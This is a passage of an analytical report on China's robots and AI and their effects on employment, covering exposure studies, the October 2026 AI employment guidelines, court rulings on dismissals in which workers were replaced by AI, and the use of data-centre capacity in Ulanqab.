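These studies follow the same cities and people over time, so their estimates depend on how much exposure to robots grows. If 30 percent of a city's jobs are in car making, which adds 20 robots per 1,000 workers, and 70 percent are in textiles, which adds 1, the city's exposure grows by 6.7 robots per 1,000 workers.

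- Cars: 0.30 × 20 = 6.0
- Textiles: 0.70 × 1 = 0.7
- Increase in exposure: 6.7 robots per 1,000 workers

A city with 5 percent of its jobs in cars and 95 percent in textiles would get 1.95, less than a third as much.

Economists use job shares from 2000 because robots were then too rare to have changed them. With current shares, a city whose car plants had already replaced half their workers with robots would seem to depend less on carmaking, and so to be less exposed to robots.

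The formula spreads each industry's robots across the country in proportion to its workers. Two cities with the same mix of industries get the same exposure, even if one paid a quarter of the price of every robot and the other paid nothing. Studies that use the formula can show how robots affected workers, but they do not isolate the robots that factories bought because of a subsidy.

### Why robots in Europe help to identify the cause

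A link between exposure to robots and jobs could still be misleading. When car sales boom, factories hire people and buy robots at the same time, which makes robots appear to increase employment. In the economic census, textile and clothing makers lost jobs between 2018 and 2023, while machinery and metal-product makers, which use many more robots, added them. Demand for the two groups of products also changed, so the census figures don't show that more robots would have saved textile jobs.

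Giuntella and colleagues deal with this by using robot adoption in nine European countries, including Germany, Italy and Sweden. If a better welding robot comes on the market, car plants in Germany and China will both buy it, but a subsidy in Guangdong or a shortage of workers in Zhejiang has little effect on what German plants buy. The economists predict each Chinese city's exposure to robots from European adoption in its industries, then test whether workers in cities with higher predicted exposure fared differently.

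The method fails if European robots affect Chinese workers in some other way. For instance, automation could make German car parts cheaper, and Chinese suppliers could lose orders as a result. The results stayed much the same when the economists accounted for each city's imports, exports and foreign investment. They also held when the economists left out electronics or cars, and when they used job shares from 1982. These checks make the causal reading fairly convincing, though a worldwide change in demand for particular goods could still affect both Europe and China.

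### What happened to exposed workers

The study follows 7,098 people who were aged 16 to 59 in 2010 and worked for wages outside farming. They answered a national household survey every two years until 2016, although data on pay and hours end in 2014. The table shows the effect of raising exposure by one standard deviation, which is how far a city's exposure in a given year typically differs from the average.

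| Outcome | Average in the sample | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 81.1% | 5.4 percentage points lower |
| Unemployed | 9.4% | 4.3 points higher |
| Neither working nor seeking work | 9.5% | 1.2 points higher, but not clearly different from zero |
| Hourly pay in main job | 19.6 yuan | 7.8% lower |
| Monthly hours in main job | 220 | 8% higher |
| Annual pay in main job | 30,483 yuan | No clear change |
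| Took technical training in past year | 4.1% | 1.1 points higher |
| Retired early | 0.4% | 0.2 points higher |

Most of the fall in employment showed up as higher unemployment, which means people were still looking for work. If robots had mainly filled jobs that nobody wanted, employment should not have fallen. However, the finding covers 2010 to 2016, and labour shortages may have grown since.

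Those who kept their jobs worked about 18 more hours a month for almost the same pay. Hourly pay fell to 92.2 percent of its former level while hours rose to 108 percent, so annual pay was 99.6 percent of what it had been (0.922 × 1.08). The fall in hourly pay is therefore not visible in annual earnings alone. Giuntella and colleagues suggest that people worked longer to make up for lower pay and because they feared losing their jobs.

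The results for pay and hours are less certain than those for employment. They come from 3,874 people over a shorter period, and European robot adoption predicts exposure to robots in China much less well in this smaller group. When the economists compared only the start and end of the period, the effects had the same directions but different sizes, with hourly pay falling by 3.4 percent and hours rising by 4.9 percent.

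Workers with a middle-school education or less lost the most. Their employment fell by 7.2 percentage points, while people with at least three years of college showed no clear loss. Men lost more employment and hourly pay than women, although women increased their hours more.

Employment fell by 6.9 points among people aged 45 to 59, compared with about 4 points among younger workers. Participation in technical training rose by 4.2 points among people aged 16 to 24 and by 1.4 points among those aged 25 to 44, but did not rise among the oldest group. Some of the oldest group retired early instead, defined as before 50 for women and before 60 for men. Retraining programmes may therefore miss the people who most need new work, since a 55-year-old welder has little time left to benefit from a new qualification.

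The comparison between cities has two limits. It follows people who already worked for wages in 2010, so it can miss new jobs that went to school-leavers or farmers who moved to the city. It also measures how more exposed cities did relative to less exposed ones, not how many jobs China lost. Like the comparison of companies under Made in China 2025, it misses any gains that both groups share.

### How households coped

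An earlier version of the paper, *How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2022), also covered family finances. The same increase in exposure raised borrowing by 10 percent, while household spending and savings did not clearly change. Families seem to have borrowed to keep up their standard of living. This works if the worker soon finds another job, but a longer spell without work leaves the household with less income and more debt.

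Families also spent 10 percent more time on their children's education and invested 24 percent more in after-school classes and activities. The number of children fell by about 1 percent, with no clear effect on marriage. Parents may have put more into education because they saw college graduates escape the losses and wanted the same protection for their children.

These household results did not appear in the journal article two years later, so they deserve more caution. The estimates that did appear had changed somewhat. For instance, the estimated increase in working hours fell from 14 percent in the 2022 version to 8 percent in the article.

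### Firms that hire and cities that lose jobs

Studies of individual companies have found more encouraging results. In *The cause and consequence of robot adoption in China*, Freeman, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked companies' robot imports from 2001 to 2012, when more than 80 percent of China's robots came from abroad. Companies that adopted robots went on to employ more people, pay higher average wages, become more productive and gain market share. Rising minimum wages had prompted some of them to automate, especially large companies and those with a lot of routine work.

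The gain in market share helps explain how both sets of results can be true. Suppose two factories in a city each employ 1,000 workers to make the same car part. One buys robots, needs 20 percent fewer workers per part, cuts its price and sells 50 percent more. The other loses 40 percent of its orders.

- Factory with robots: 1,000 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 1,200 workers
- Factory without robots: 1,000 × 0.6 = 600 workers
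- City total: 1,800 workers, down from 2,000

Researchers would correctly find 200 new jobs if they studied only the first factory, and a loss of 200 if they studied the whole city. Production rises by 5 percent over the same period. If the second factory were in another province, the first city would gain 200 jobs and the other would lose 400. Mayors therefore have a reason to subsidise robots even when the country loses jobs overall, much as local governments gain from luring investment away from one another.

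Other differences may also matter. Companies that buy robots may have been about to expand anyway, and Freeman and colleagues' study period ends before most of the boom. Average wages can also rise because the staff changes. If a factory replaces ten packers with three higher-paid technicians, its average wage goes up even if nobody gets a raise.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Discussion of "How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?"* (Su, 2025) summarises a paper by Hu and Ma that provides the most direct evidence on robot subsidies. Municipal subsidies led to more innovation in robotics and helped large firms, but discouraged new firms from entering. In Hu and Ma's model, subsidies raise total output and automation but lower total factor productivity, because they widen the gap in automation between firms.

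The gap widens because a subsidy cuts the price of a robot but not the cost of raising money to buy it. The model compares the wage with each firm's full cost of automation:

incentive to automate = wage ÷ (robot cost after subsidy + the firm's financing cost)

In a hypothetical example, the wage is 100 and a robot costs 80. A large firm pays nothing extra for financing, while a small firm pays 40. Before any subsidy, the ratio of the wage to the total robot cost is 1.25 for the large firm and 0.83 for the small one. A 25 percent subsidy lowers the robot's price to 60 and raises the ratios to 1.67 and 1.00. Both firms then have more reason to automate, but the gap between their ratios grows from 0.42 to 0.67. A loan guarantee for small firms would narrow this gap. Without one, a subsidy open to every firm on equal terms, as fair competition review requires, can still favour the largest.

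*Robots as guardians* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that robots also reduced deaths at work. One standard deviation more exposure to robots lowered deaths by 0.0133 a year per 1,000 residents, against an average of 0.0351. In a city of five million, that would be about 66 fewer deaths a year. Because the rate is per resident rather than per worker, some of the fall could come from fewer people working in factories. But the fall in employment that Giuntella and colleagues found is too small to explain a 38 percent drop in deaths on its own. This supports AI Plus's call to put machines into dangerous jobs first.

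Niño Zarazúa and Wang (2026), in *Automation Exposure, Occupational Mobility, and Income Inequality in China*, used more recent data from the same household survey, covering 2014 to 2022. They rated each person's occupation by how routine its tasks are and added a measure of exposure to imported robots. People in more routine work had lower incomes, and the losses were larger among older workers, as before, but also among the more educated.

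The results on education may differ from the earlier ones because the studies measure different things. Giuntella and colleagues looked at robots in a city's industries, and those robots mostly do manual work. Routine tasks also include bookkeeping and data entry, which office software can automate, and educated clerks have higher salaries to lose. The newer finding is an association, so it is weaker evidence of causation than the comparison based on European robots.

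### What carries over to AI

The contrast between companies and cities should carry over to AI. If one textile mill uses AI to cut its costs, it may hire people while its competitors lay them off. Reports from successful adopters, such as the Suzhou mill with China Telecom's system, are therefore weak evidence about employment across the industry. The effects of robots on older workers and household debt are also a reasonable warning for factory towns, and they lend some support to the State Council's October 2026 call for caution over AI in labour-intensive industries.

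The evidence applies most directly to AI-controlled robots. China's current five-year plan directs AI research towards physical uses and puts robotics at the centre of the industrial system, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). A robot that can handle soft cloth or sort mixed parts would automate the jobs of workers whom older robots could not replace, many of whom have little schooling.

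The pattern of losses is less likely to hold for AI in offices. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) uses an American database of occupations to rate how exposed jobs are to robots. Exposure falls from 0.85 standard deviations above the average in jobs that need the least education to 1.22 below it in those that need the most. It also falls as pay rises. Language models write text and code, so they reach many well-paid jobs with little exposure to robots. A college education protected workers from the robots of the 2010s but may not protect accountants or programmers from AI.

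AI may also spread at a different pace from robots. A factory has to buy a robot, install it and rebuild the production line around it, which gives workers some time to adjust. An office can start using an AI model over the internet within days, although changing how people work usually takes longer.

Estimates of exposure describe what machines could do, not how many people will lose their jobs. A 2016 estimate cited by Giuntella and colleagues put 77 percent of Chinese jobs at high risk of automation, yet industrial employment fell only slightly between 2018 and 2023. Growing demand and new kinds of work can offset much of the displacement, though this does not help a welder who has lost a job.

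The standard design will be harder to use for AI. It works for robots because they went mainly into a few industries. Suppose an AI tool spreads more evenly, with 5 users per 1,000 workers in cars and 4 in textiles. The two example cities, one with 30 percent of its jobs in cars and the other with 5 percent, would then have exposures of 4.3 and 4.05. With exposures this close, economists could hardly separate the effect of AI from everything else that happened in the two cities. AI also has no equivalent of the federation's yearly count, since one software licence may serve a single clerk or a whole factory. Comparing occupations, as Niño Zarazúa and Wang do for routine work, is more promising because AI affects a translator and a plumber very differently even in the same city.

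## AI and jobs: employment rules, court cases and labour-market data

The evidence on AI and employment in China so far consists mainly of official targets, one set of national guidelines, a few rulings on dismissals and some early data from job advertisements.

### Employment targets and the June 2026 plan

In recent years, the government has set annual targets of more than 12 million new urban jobs and an urban unemployment rate of about 5.5 percent. It met both in 2025, when unemployment averaged 5.2 percent (Li, 2026, *New policies seek to boost employment*) and cities added 12.67 million jobs (Qiu, 2026, *人工智能越来越强,咱们的“饭碗”还端得稳吗?*). Cities added another 10.52 million jobs in the first nine months of 2026 (Global Times, 2026, *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks*), or 88 percent of 12 million.

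Neither figure is a good measure of how AI affects jobs. The count of new urban jobs subtracts people who retire or die, but not those who lose their jobs. If one company dismisses 100 clerks and another hires them, the count rises by 100 although total employment is the same. Dismissals do raise the unemployment rate, but the workforce is so large that even the loss of a million jobs, about 0.2 percent of the 429 million that the last economic census counted outside farming, would barely change it. The rate also misses dismissed clerks who start delivering meals, because they count as employed.

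The National Bureau of Statistics put unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds who were not students at 18.9 percent in August 2025, more than three times the overall urban rate. The rate is usually high in August because new graduates have just started looking for work. The number of graduates reached another record in 2026, according to Huanqiu's *把握产业变革下的三重就业机遇* (2026), and the government aimed to subsidise more than 10 million training places that year.

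In June 2026 the State Council issued an employment plan running to 2030. It identifies the mismatch between workers and available jobs as the main problem. Officials must at minimum avoid large-scale unemployment, and must also get at least one member of every jobless household into work. The plan prioritises stable employment in labour-intensive industries, according to Huang in *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs*. It also orders the state to monitor how AI creates and destroys jobs, which The Next Web's *China’s new five-year plan makes tracking AI’s hit to jobs* calls a political hedge behind the country's AI expansion.

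### The guidelines of October 2026

The labour ministry had promised a separate document on AI and jobs in January. It appeared on 23 October as *关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见* (2026), guidelines that the General Office of the State Council had signed a week earlier. They contain 18 tasks in six areas:

- creating jobs through AI (tasks 1 to 4)
- introducing AI in ways that preserve jobs (5 to 7)
- education and training (8 and 9)
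- employment services (10 to 12)
- workers' rights, social insurance and pay (13 to 15)
- monitoring job risks and responding to them (16 to 18)

*China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) describes the plan as a shift away from reacting to layoffs. Most of its text is about growth. Rich eastern provinces are to develop core AI industries, while central and western ones take on related work such as data labelling and assembling smart devices. Small companies should get cheap, simple digital tools. Officials are to recognise new occupations, such as AI trainer, faster. Factories and farms should favour methods in which people and machines work together.

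Some of these new jobs may not last. Data labellers and AI trainers prepare examples for AI models or check their output, and newer models can do part of that work. In the best-known Chinese court case about replacement by AI, the worker had this kind of job.

Tasks 6 and 7 of the guidelines deal directly with displacement. Officials should promote AI first in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. In labour-intensive industries, officials should be prudent about the "scope, intensity and pace" of its use and reduce the impact on workers as far as possible. This leaves a lot to local judgement. A clothing factory in a coastal city can be both labour-intensive and short of workers, so a mayor could cite task 6 either to speed up its automation or to slow it down.

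Task 7 introduces a job-risk assessment, which officials must carry out when they review an AI project that concerns market access (roughly, when a company needs official permission to enter the field) and could cause a large shock to employment. A city deciding whether to license a fleet of driverless taxis would presumably have to consider what happens to its taxi drivers, and the departments involved must organise help for those who need new work. An insurance company normally needs no such permission to install a chatbot in its call centre. For such projects, the guidelines call for an assessment only "in light of actual conditions".

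The guidelines do not define a large shock, prescribe a method for measuring one, or require officials to reject a project that fails the assessment. Another weakness, shared with fair competition review, is that the local government assessing a project will often be the one that wanted it.

### Duties, encouragement and money

The wording of a Chinese policy document shows how binding each part is. Companies may decline to do what the General Office "encourages" (鼓励). When it says that departments "must" (要) act, superiors can hold officials to it, but workers cannot sue on that basis because such guidelines create no new legal rights.

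| Measure | Who should act | Force of the wording | Money named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-risk assessment for high-impact projects that concern market access | Officials | Instruction | None |
| Job-risk assessment for other AI projects | Officials | Depends on actual conditions | None |
| AI first in dangerous or understaffed work | Officials | Instruction without a quota | None |
| Prudent pace in labour-intensive industries | Officials | "As far as possible" | None |
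| Unemployment buffer period, with early notice and help in finding new work | Companies | Encouragement to explore | None |
| Advice, training and job offers for displaced workers | Employment services | Instruction, for people who qualify | Existing schemes |
| Full and prompt unemployment benefits | Insurance authorities | Instruction, for people who qualify | Unemployment insurance |
| Lawful pay, rest and safe conditions | Companies | Existing legal duty | Employers pay |

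The buffer period is the newest and vaguest idea. A company introducing AI on a large scale would tell the affected workers in advance and help them retrain or move to another post, but the guidelines do not say how long the period should last. Suppose a call centre kept 100 workers for six months after its software could replace them, at 8,000 yuan a month each. It would pay 4.8 million yuan in wages, partly offset by whatever their work was still worth. A profitable bank might accept this cost to protect its reputation, but a small contractor probably would not unless the government shared it, and the General Office names no fund for this.

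Unemployment benefits are funded, but they go only to people who have paid into the insurance scheme and meet its conditions, so a graduate who has never had a job does not qualify. Task 14 encourages casual and platform workers to join the main urban pension scheme and expands a trial of injury insurance for them, but neither measure replaces lost income.

Chinese experts have called for further measures. In comments collected by Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), Liu Enzhi of Tsinghua University proposes a safety net that gives workers a stable income while they change jobs. Wei Qijia, a researcher at a centre under the NDRC, wants the state to regulate job cuts that bring no matching benefit to society. The economist Cai Fang considers AI's effect on employment highly uncertain, so he wants institutions in place before it arrives. In *How to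 View the Impact of AI on Employment*, Cai also recommends reforming household registration, which ties many public services to a person's official home town. Without reform, a migrant who loses a factory job in Guangdong may have to return to an inland village for some kinds of help.

### Four dismissals

China's existing labour law protects workers more firmly than the guidelines do. An employer may not dismiss someone simply because the work can be done more cheaply another way. It needs a ground that the Labour Contract Law recognises, and companies that replace people with AI have relied on Article 40. This article allows dismissal if a major change in the "objective circumstances" on which the contract was based makes the contract impossible to perform, and the employer has tried and failed to agree new terms with the worker. The employer must also give 30 days' written notice or an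 extra month's pay.

Between December 2025 and November 2026, courts and labour authorities publicised at least four cases that tested this clause. In China, labour disputes go to arbitration before they can reach a court. Chen and Qin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* describes the Beijing and Hangzhou cases. China Youth Daily's *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿* (2026) and Workers' Daily's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员违法吗？法官详解* (2026) cover the Guangzhou case. Shuimu's *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工* (2026), a report by a local news site, covers the most recent case, from Yantai.

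| City | Worker | What the company did | Who ruled for the worker | Payment ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Liu, who had collected map data by hand since 2009 | Switched to automatic collection with AI and closed the unit | Arbitrators | Compensation for unlawful dismissal |
| Hangzhou | Zhou, who checked sentences written by AI models | Offered another post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, then dismissed him when he refused | Arbitrators and two courts | More than 260,000 yuan |
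| Guangzhou | Wei, a graphic designer for three years | Brought in an AI drawing tool and abolished the post | Two courts, after arbitrators had backed the company | About 35,000 yuan, on top of 41,000 already paid |
| Yantai | Kang, a cashier in a finance department since 2015 | Abolished the post because of a smart finance system | Arbitrators and a court | 78,000 yuan, on top of severance already paid |

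The employers' main difficulty was that they had chosen to adopt AI. Guidelines from Beijing's high court and arbitration bodies reserve "objective change" for events an employer can neither foresee nor control, such as a natural disaster, a change in government policy or a forced relocation. Beijing's labour bureau found that Liu's employer had made a deliberate business decision and then passed the risk on to its employee. The Hangzhou court similarly treated adopting AI as a strategy for staying competitive.

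The companies also struggled to show that the contracts had become impossible to perform. In Guangzhou the employer still needed designers. It had created a post of "all-round designer" for larger projects, and Wei told the court he would have taken it. In Yantai the rest of the finance department kept working as before. The company documented how it had decided to reorganise, but did not show that the new software made it necessary to abolish Kang's post.

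The employers had also failed to negotiate properly. Zhou's company offered him another post with a 40 percent pay cut, which the courts thought too severe for the offer to be reasonable. Wei's employer discussed only the terms of his departure. Kang's employer had rated the cashier unsuitable for every vacancy before the talks began, and said during the talks that it would not pursue a transfer. The company's trade union objected in writing that the employer had skipped the required consultation. The union could not stop the dismissal, but the court later cited its objection.

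Zhou's case drew the most attention abroad. Legal scholars welcomed it as a reassuring sign for labour rights, according to Michigan Public's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026), while The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026) calls it an implicit warning to other employers. The Hangzhou court advised companies to retrain people for more advanced work first and, if a transfer is unavoidable, to make a reasonable offer and pay any extra commuting or housing costs.

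### What employers may still do

Some headlines went further than the rulings. *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds* (Swezey, 2026) describes the decision more narrowly in its text, as barring firms from dismissing employees just to replace them with AI. Chen Shiyuan, the judge who handled Wei's appeal, told Workers' Daily that there is no blanket rule. In her view, AI could count as a major change if it had transformed an industry or occupation in a way the employer could not have resisted, foreseen or reasonably controlled. The job's function would also have to be permanently gone, with no prospect of saving the contract through training or a transfer.

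As AI spreads, a translation agency can more easily argue under this test that it cannot resist a technology all its competitors use. However, it will have more difficulty arguing that it did not foresee the change, at least for contracts signed after about 2023.

None of the four companies used Article 41 of the Labour Contract Law, which permits mass layoffs after a "major technological innovation" if the company still has too many workers after changing their contracts. It applies to cuts of at least 20 people, or at least a tenth of the staff. The company must explain the plan to the union or the whole workforce 30 days ahead, listen to their views and report the plan to the labour authorities. A large firm that installs AI may therefore have a clearer legal basis for dismissing 30 people than for dismissing one.

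Other methods attract even less attention. An employer can offer a worker enough money to leave by agreement, decline to renew a fixed-term contract or leave a post empty when someone resigns. All four companies said openly that technology had made the job unnecessary, so the workers could easily show what had happened. A more careful employer might blame weak sales instead. Yin Feiyang, a doctoral researcher quoted by China Youth Daily, thinks the present rules fit AI poorly and wants a legal duty to retrain and resettle workers. Hong Guibin, a labour lawyer in Shanghai, sees no gap in the law and thinks the question is how to apply it.

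Courts and labour bureaus chose these disputes for publication as "typical cases", which guide other courts but do not bind them. The cases show what the law requires of employers, but they cannot be used to measure how often companies replace people with AI. They leave out workers who settled or never complained, and applicants whom a company decided not to hire. The Guangzhou arbitrators ruled for the employer, so workers may well have lost similar cases that nobody publicised.

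### What job advertisements and surveys can show

Job advertisements can show labour-market changes that don't lead to court cases. Researchers score each occupation for AI exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do. They can then use difference-in-differences, the method used to study Made in China 2025, to compare changes in advertisements for more and less exposed occupations.

The property slump, the ban on for-profit tutoring and the campaign against the platforms all reduced hiring for office jobs in China, where exposure to AI is also high. In a study that starts in 2021, job losses from these earlier shocks could easily be mistaken for effects of AI. Job advertisements are also an imperfect measure of employment, since one may cover 50 vacancies and another none.

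The largest recent study to include mainland China is PwC's *2026全球人工智能就业晴雨表* (2026), in which the consultancy analysed more than a billion advertisements from six continents. Its headline results are these:

- The skills that employers ask for changed twice as fast in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. This gap was 75 percent wider than a year earlier.
- Entry-level jobs with high exposure were seven times as likely as those with low exposure to call for abilities such as leadership and strategic thinking, which employers used to expect only of senior staff.
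- In 22 percent of advertised jobs, AI takes over basic tasks and leaves people the specialised ones. In 52 percent it takes over complex tasks, so that the job needs less expertise.
- Companies with the largest productivity gains also raised pay and hired more people.

The result for entry-level jobs matters most for young graduates. Junior staff have traditionally learned by doing simple work, such as drafting routine documents or checking figures. If AI does that work and employers want judgement from the start, graduates have fewer ways to develop that judgement. But these results pool many countries, so the effect in China could be larger or smaller. The study also describes what employers ask for in job advertisements, not how many graduates they hire.

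PwC's finding about growing companies needs the same caution as the studies of factories that bought robots, because the new jobs may displace jobs at competitors. PwC also sells advice on adopting AI, so it has an interest in interpreting the data optimistically.

New AI-related postings on the Chinese recruitment platform Maimai rose by 789 percent in the first seven months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). Without the number of postings, it is impossible to tell how many jobs this increase represents. Some of it may also be relabelling, as when a company that used to advertise for a "data analyst" now asks for an "AI data analyst". Huanqiu cites market data showing 3.5 openings for every qualified AI specialist, and 5.2 in robotics. These shortages benefit engineers, but a cashier like Kang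 is unlikely to fill the openings.

Li Tao and Luo Ao (2026), in *智能时代的就业生态韧性建构*, combined 405 questionnaires from several industries with interviews of 40 policymakers, workers and experts. They found that AI breaks up traditional jobs and makes new kinds of work possible, and that training lags behind the change in skills. The sample can show what people in different industries have noticed, but it is too small to estimate job losses reliably in any one industry.

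Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) describes Elowen Wu, an economics graduate who had used chatbots throughout her studies. When she began an internship at an AI start-up in June 2026, she felt her skills were close to zero and asked on social media whether AI would replace her. The court rulings protect people who already have an employment contract, so they do little for someone in her position.

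The government may produce better evidence. Task 17 of the guidelines calls for a special survey of how far AI has spread, which jobs it creates and replaces, and how demand for skills is changing. Other tasks call for ministries to share data on AI and employment, and for regional and industry early-warning models. If the results become public, researchers could compare occupations and cities directly instead of inferring job losses from job advertisements.

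### Office work and factory work

All four publicised cases involve information work (map data, text, design and payments) rather than production lines. This fits the expectation that today's AI, unlike robots, will affect offices first, but four selected cases are weak evidence for any pattern. Office workers may also be more likely to sue, because they have written contracts and more to gain from an award based on their salary.

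If the pattern is real, the guidelines partly target the wrong industries. They call for a slower pace in labour-intensive industries, a term usually associated with clothing, toys and electronics assembly. Officials could apply it to call centres and shops, but probably not to accounting or software, where a few highly paid people do the work. Accountants and programmers would have to rely on labour law and the voluntary buffer period.

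The emphasis on factories still makes sense as insurance, because a town that depends on textile mills has few other employers, and the oldest workers were the least likely to retrain after the robot boom. An accountant who loses a job in Shanghai has more places to apply. Qiu also accepts that AI may take over standardised, entry-level and general jobs, which include many office jobs, but argues that earlier technologies created more work than they destroyed. China recognised more than 70 new occupations between 2021 and 2025, many of them digital. This shows that the economy is changing, but not how many people work in those occupations.

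### Protection, slower adoption or neither

The rulings put the cost of technological change on employers, as Tolomia (2026), in *China is trying to stop AI from becoming a layoff machine*, argues. How much protection this gives depends on the amount. A worker whose employer dismisses them lawfully under Article 40 gets about one month's pay for each year of service. Article 87 doubles this if the dismissal was unlawful. The penalty for breaking the law is therefore roughly one extra month's pay per year of service:

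- after 1 year: 1 extra month
- after 5 years: 5 extra months
- after 15 years: 15 extra months

Wei's extra 35,000 yuan was a little over four months' pay, judging by the 8,000 yuan he received in place of a month's notice. Zhou's 260,000 yuan was about ten months' pay. If that was the full doubled amount, he would have been due half of it in a lawful dismissal. A company that expects to avoid paying a salary for years could pay such sums and still save money. Workers can also ask for their jobs back under the same law, but in all four cases they received money.

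The rules are therefore unlikely to slow AI adoption much in companies with young workforces. They could slow it more in older firms, including many in traditional industries, where dismissing large numbers of long-serving workers would be expensive. Some delay may be worthwhile if it gives a 50-year-old bookkeeper time to learn a new job. But a mill that has to keep paying for work it no longer needs has less money for new machines and may lose orders to a competitor that started with fewer staff.

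Employers may also respond by hiring less. If every new employee becomes harder to dismiss each year, a company that is unsure what AI will do in three years has a reason to wait, use contractors or offer only a short contract. Protecting existing staff would then harm graduates, among others, and their unemployment rate is already the highest. This is a common argument against strict dismissal rules in any country, but nobody has yet tested it for AI in China.

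Weak enforcement is the more immediate concern. Sina's *以AI替代为由优化员工合法吗* (2026) reports that Zhou's dispute lasted more than a year. Kang's employer first proposed the dismissal two years before the Yantai court publicised its ruling. Someone with one year's service and a small claim has little reason to fight for that long. People without an employment contract, such as many freelance illustrators and delivery riders, cannot use these provisions.

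The October guidelines are harder still to enforce, since companies may ignore the buffer period and officials decide for themselves how prudent to be. Those officials also face competing instructions, because AI Plus sets adoption targets for 2027 and 2030. A local government can report how many AI projects it has approved but has no comparable figure for the jobs it saved by delaying one. The guidelines add AI to the risks officials must watch under the existing system for preventing large-scale unemployment. This gives a mayor a strong reason to act when a big factory plans to dismiss thousands of people at once, but much less reason to notice when hundreds of offices each stop hiring one junior clerk.

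## Competitiveness observed in data centres, factories and exports

Data centres, factories and export markets are a more practical test of Chinese policy than plans and budgets, because customers decide whether to use what companies have built. A full data centre or a rising export share is a sign of competitiveness, but does not show whether the project was worth its cost.

### Ulanqab

Ulanqab, where Xi gave his October warning about disorderly development, used to be known as China's "potato capital". Companies have signed up for 109 computing projects there, with a total investment of more than 700 billion yuan (Zhang, 2026, *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging as a computing hub*). The city has fewer than two million residents, so that is over 350,000 yuan per person. Newtalk reported a lower number, almost 90 planned data centres, perhaps because some centres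 involve more than one project.

Most of this exists only on paper. The agreements cover more than 7 million standard racks, according to People's Daily's *Grassland city in N China's Inner Mongolia transforms into an AI computing hub* (2026). A rack is a cabinet that holds servers, and a "standard" rack is an accounting unit of 2.5 kilowatts, so one powerful AI cabinet can count as 20 or more. The whole country had 15.56 million, according to 华龙网's *1556万架标准机架、智能算力规模全球第二！一批算力项目迎来新进展* (2026). If Zhang's figures use the same unit, Ulanqab stands as follows:

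- agreed: more than 7 million racks, or 45 percent of the present national stock
- built: 720,000, about a tenth of those agreed
- in operation: 460,000, or 64 percent of those built

Outside air can cool servers in the city for nearly ten months a year, electricity costs as little as 0.32 yuan per kilowatt-hour, and data reach Beijing in 2.1 milliseconds. Huawei came to discuss a data centre in 2013 and Apple signed an agreement in 2018, both well before the AI boom.

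Electricity use gives a rough idea of how busy the centres are. They consumed 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). 虎嗅's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) puts the capacity online that year at about 1.2 gigawatts, which would use 10.5 billion kilowatt-hours if it ran at full power all year. Actual consumption was 41 percent of that. Some centres probably opened partway through the year, so those already running may have used a larger share of their capacity.

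Power could also limit the city's growth. Built and planned capacity totals 12.5 gigawatts, which would need about 110 billion kilowatt-hours a year at full power. Local officials told Xinhua that nearby wind and solar sites could supply more than 30 billion, which they said was enough for future growth. That would be enough only if companies build a fraction of what they have agreed, or run much of it well below full power. CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres as AI boom takes root* (2026) identifies water as another possible limit, since the region is prone to drought. Regional rules forbid data centres from cooling their servers with groundwater, and the operator VNET says its centre uses only reclaimed water.

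The largest benefit for local people so far is construction work. Nearly 30,000 builders are working on 22 projects, but those jobs will end when the buildings are finished. Suppliers may bring a longer-lasting benefit. Xinyueda, a local company founded in 2018, makes about 200 server cabinets a day for customers including ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. AI investment also supports metalworking through such orders, and metalworking is one of the industries that policy is meant to preserve.

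### Occupied racks and busy processors

On 25 November 2026, *算力供给要避免“一哄而上”*, an article in the Central Party School's newspaper, the *Study Times*, warned against a rush to build computing capacity. It criticised local governments that had seized land and resources early to get an "entry ticket" to the industry and bought chips without asking who would use them. If a data centre finds no customers, the local state-owned company that built it still has to pay for the building, equipment and power supply. The article said this could lead to long-term debt and even financial risk.

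The article also put national rack occupancy at 71.4 percent at the end of June, according to Radar Digital. IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026) reports that Xie Cun, an industry ministry official, announced the ministry's figure at a briefing on 20 July.

Rack occupancy measures the share of rack space that has equipment in it, while processor use measures the share of time the chips are working. Suppose operators have filled 714 of a hall's 1,000 racks with identical AI servers, and the chips work 30 percent of the time. The hall then delivers about 21 percent of the computing it could if it were full and always busy (0.714 × 0.30). A city can therefore report high occupancy while most of its computing power goes unused.

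| Measure | Result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rack occupancy | 71.4%, June 2026 | All computing facilities |
| AI processor time used | 36.8%, 2025 | 1.4 billion of 3.8 billion chip-hours |
| Average use of AI chips | About 30%, 2025 | AI computing centres |
| Use of companies' general-purpose centres | 10–15% | Ordinary computing |

The last three figures appear in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (Guo Jin, 2026), a commentary for the business news outlet Yicai, and 虎嗅 gives the chip-hours behind the second. Guo contrasts them with a vacancy rate of about 1 percent in North American data centres, but that rate measures unleased space. The closer Chinese equivalent is the 28.6 percent of rack space without equipment. The difference between these two rates is still large, but much smaller than the difference between 1 percent and the 63 percent of Chinese AI processor time that goes unused.

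Some idle time is normal. Fang Lei, chairman of the computing company 九章云极, told China Securities Journal that customers other than the developers of large models rarely use more than 20 percent of a processor's capacity for a single task. Fang has an interest in making this point, because his company charges customers for the computing they actually use. Sharing chips among many customers would reduce the waste, which is one reason the government is building a national computing network.

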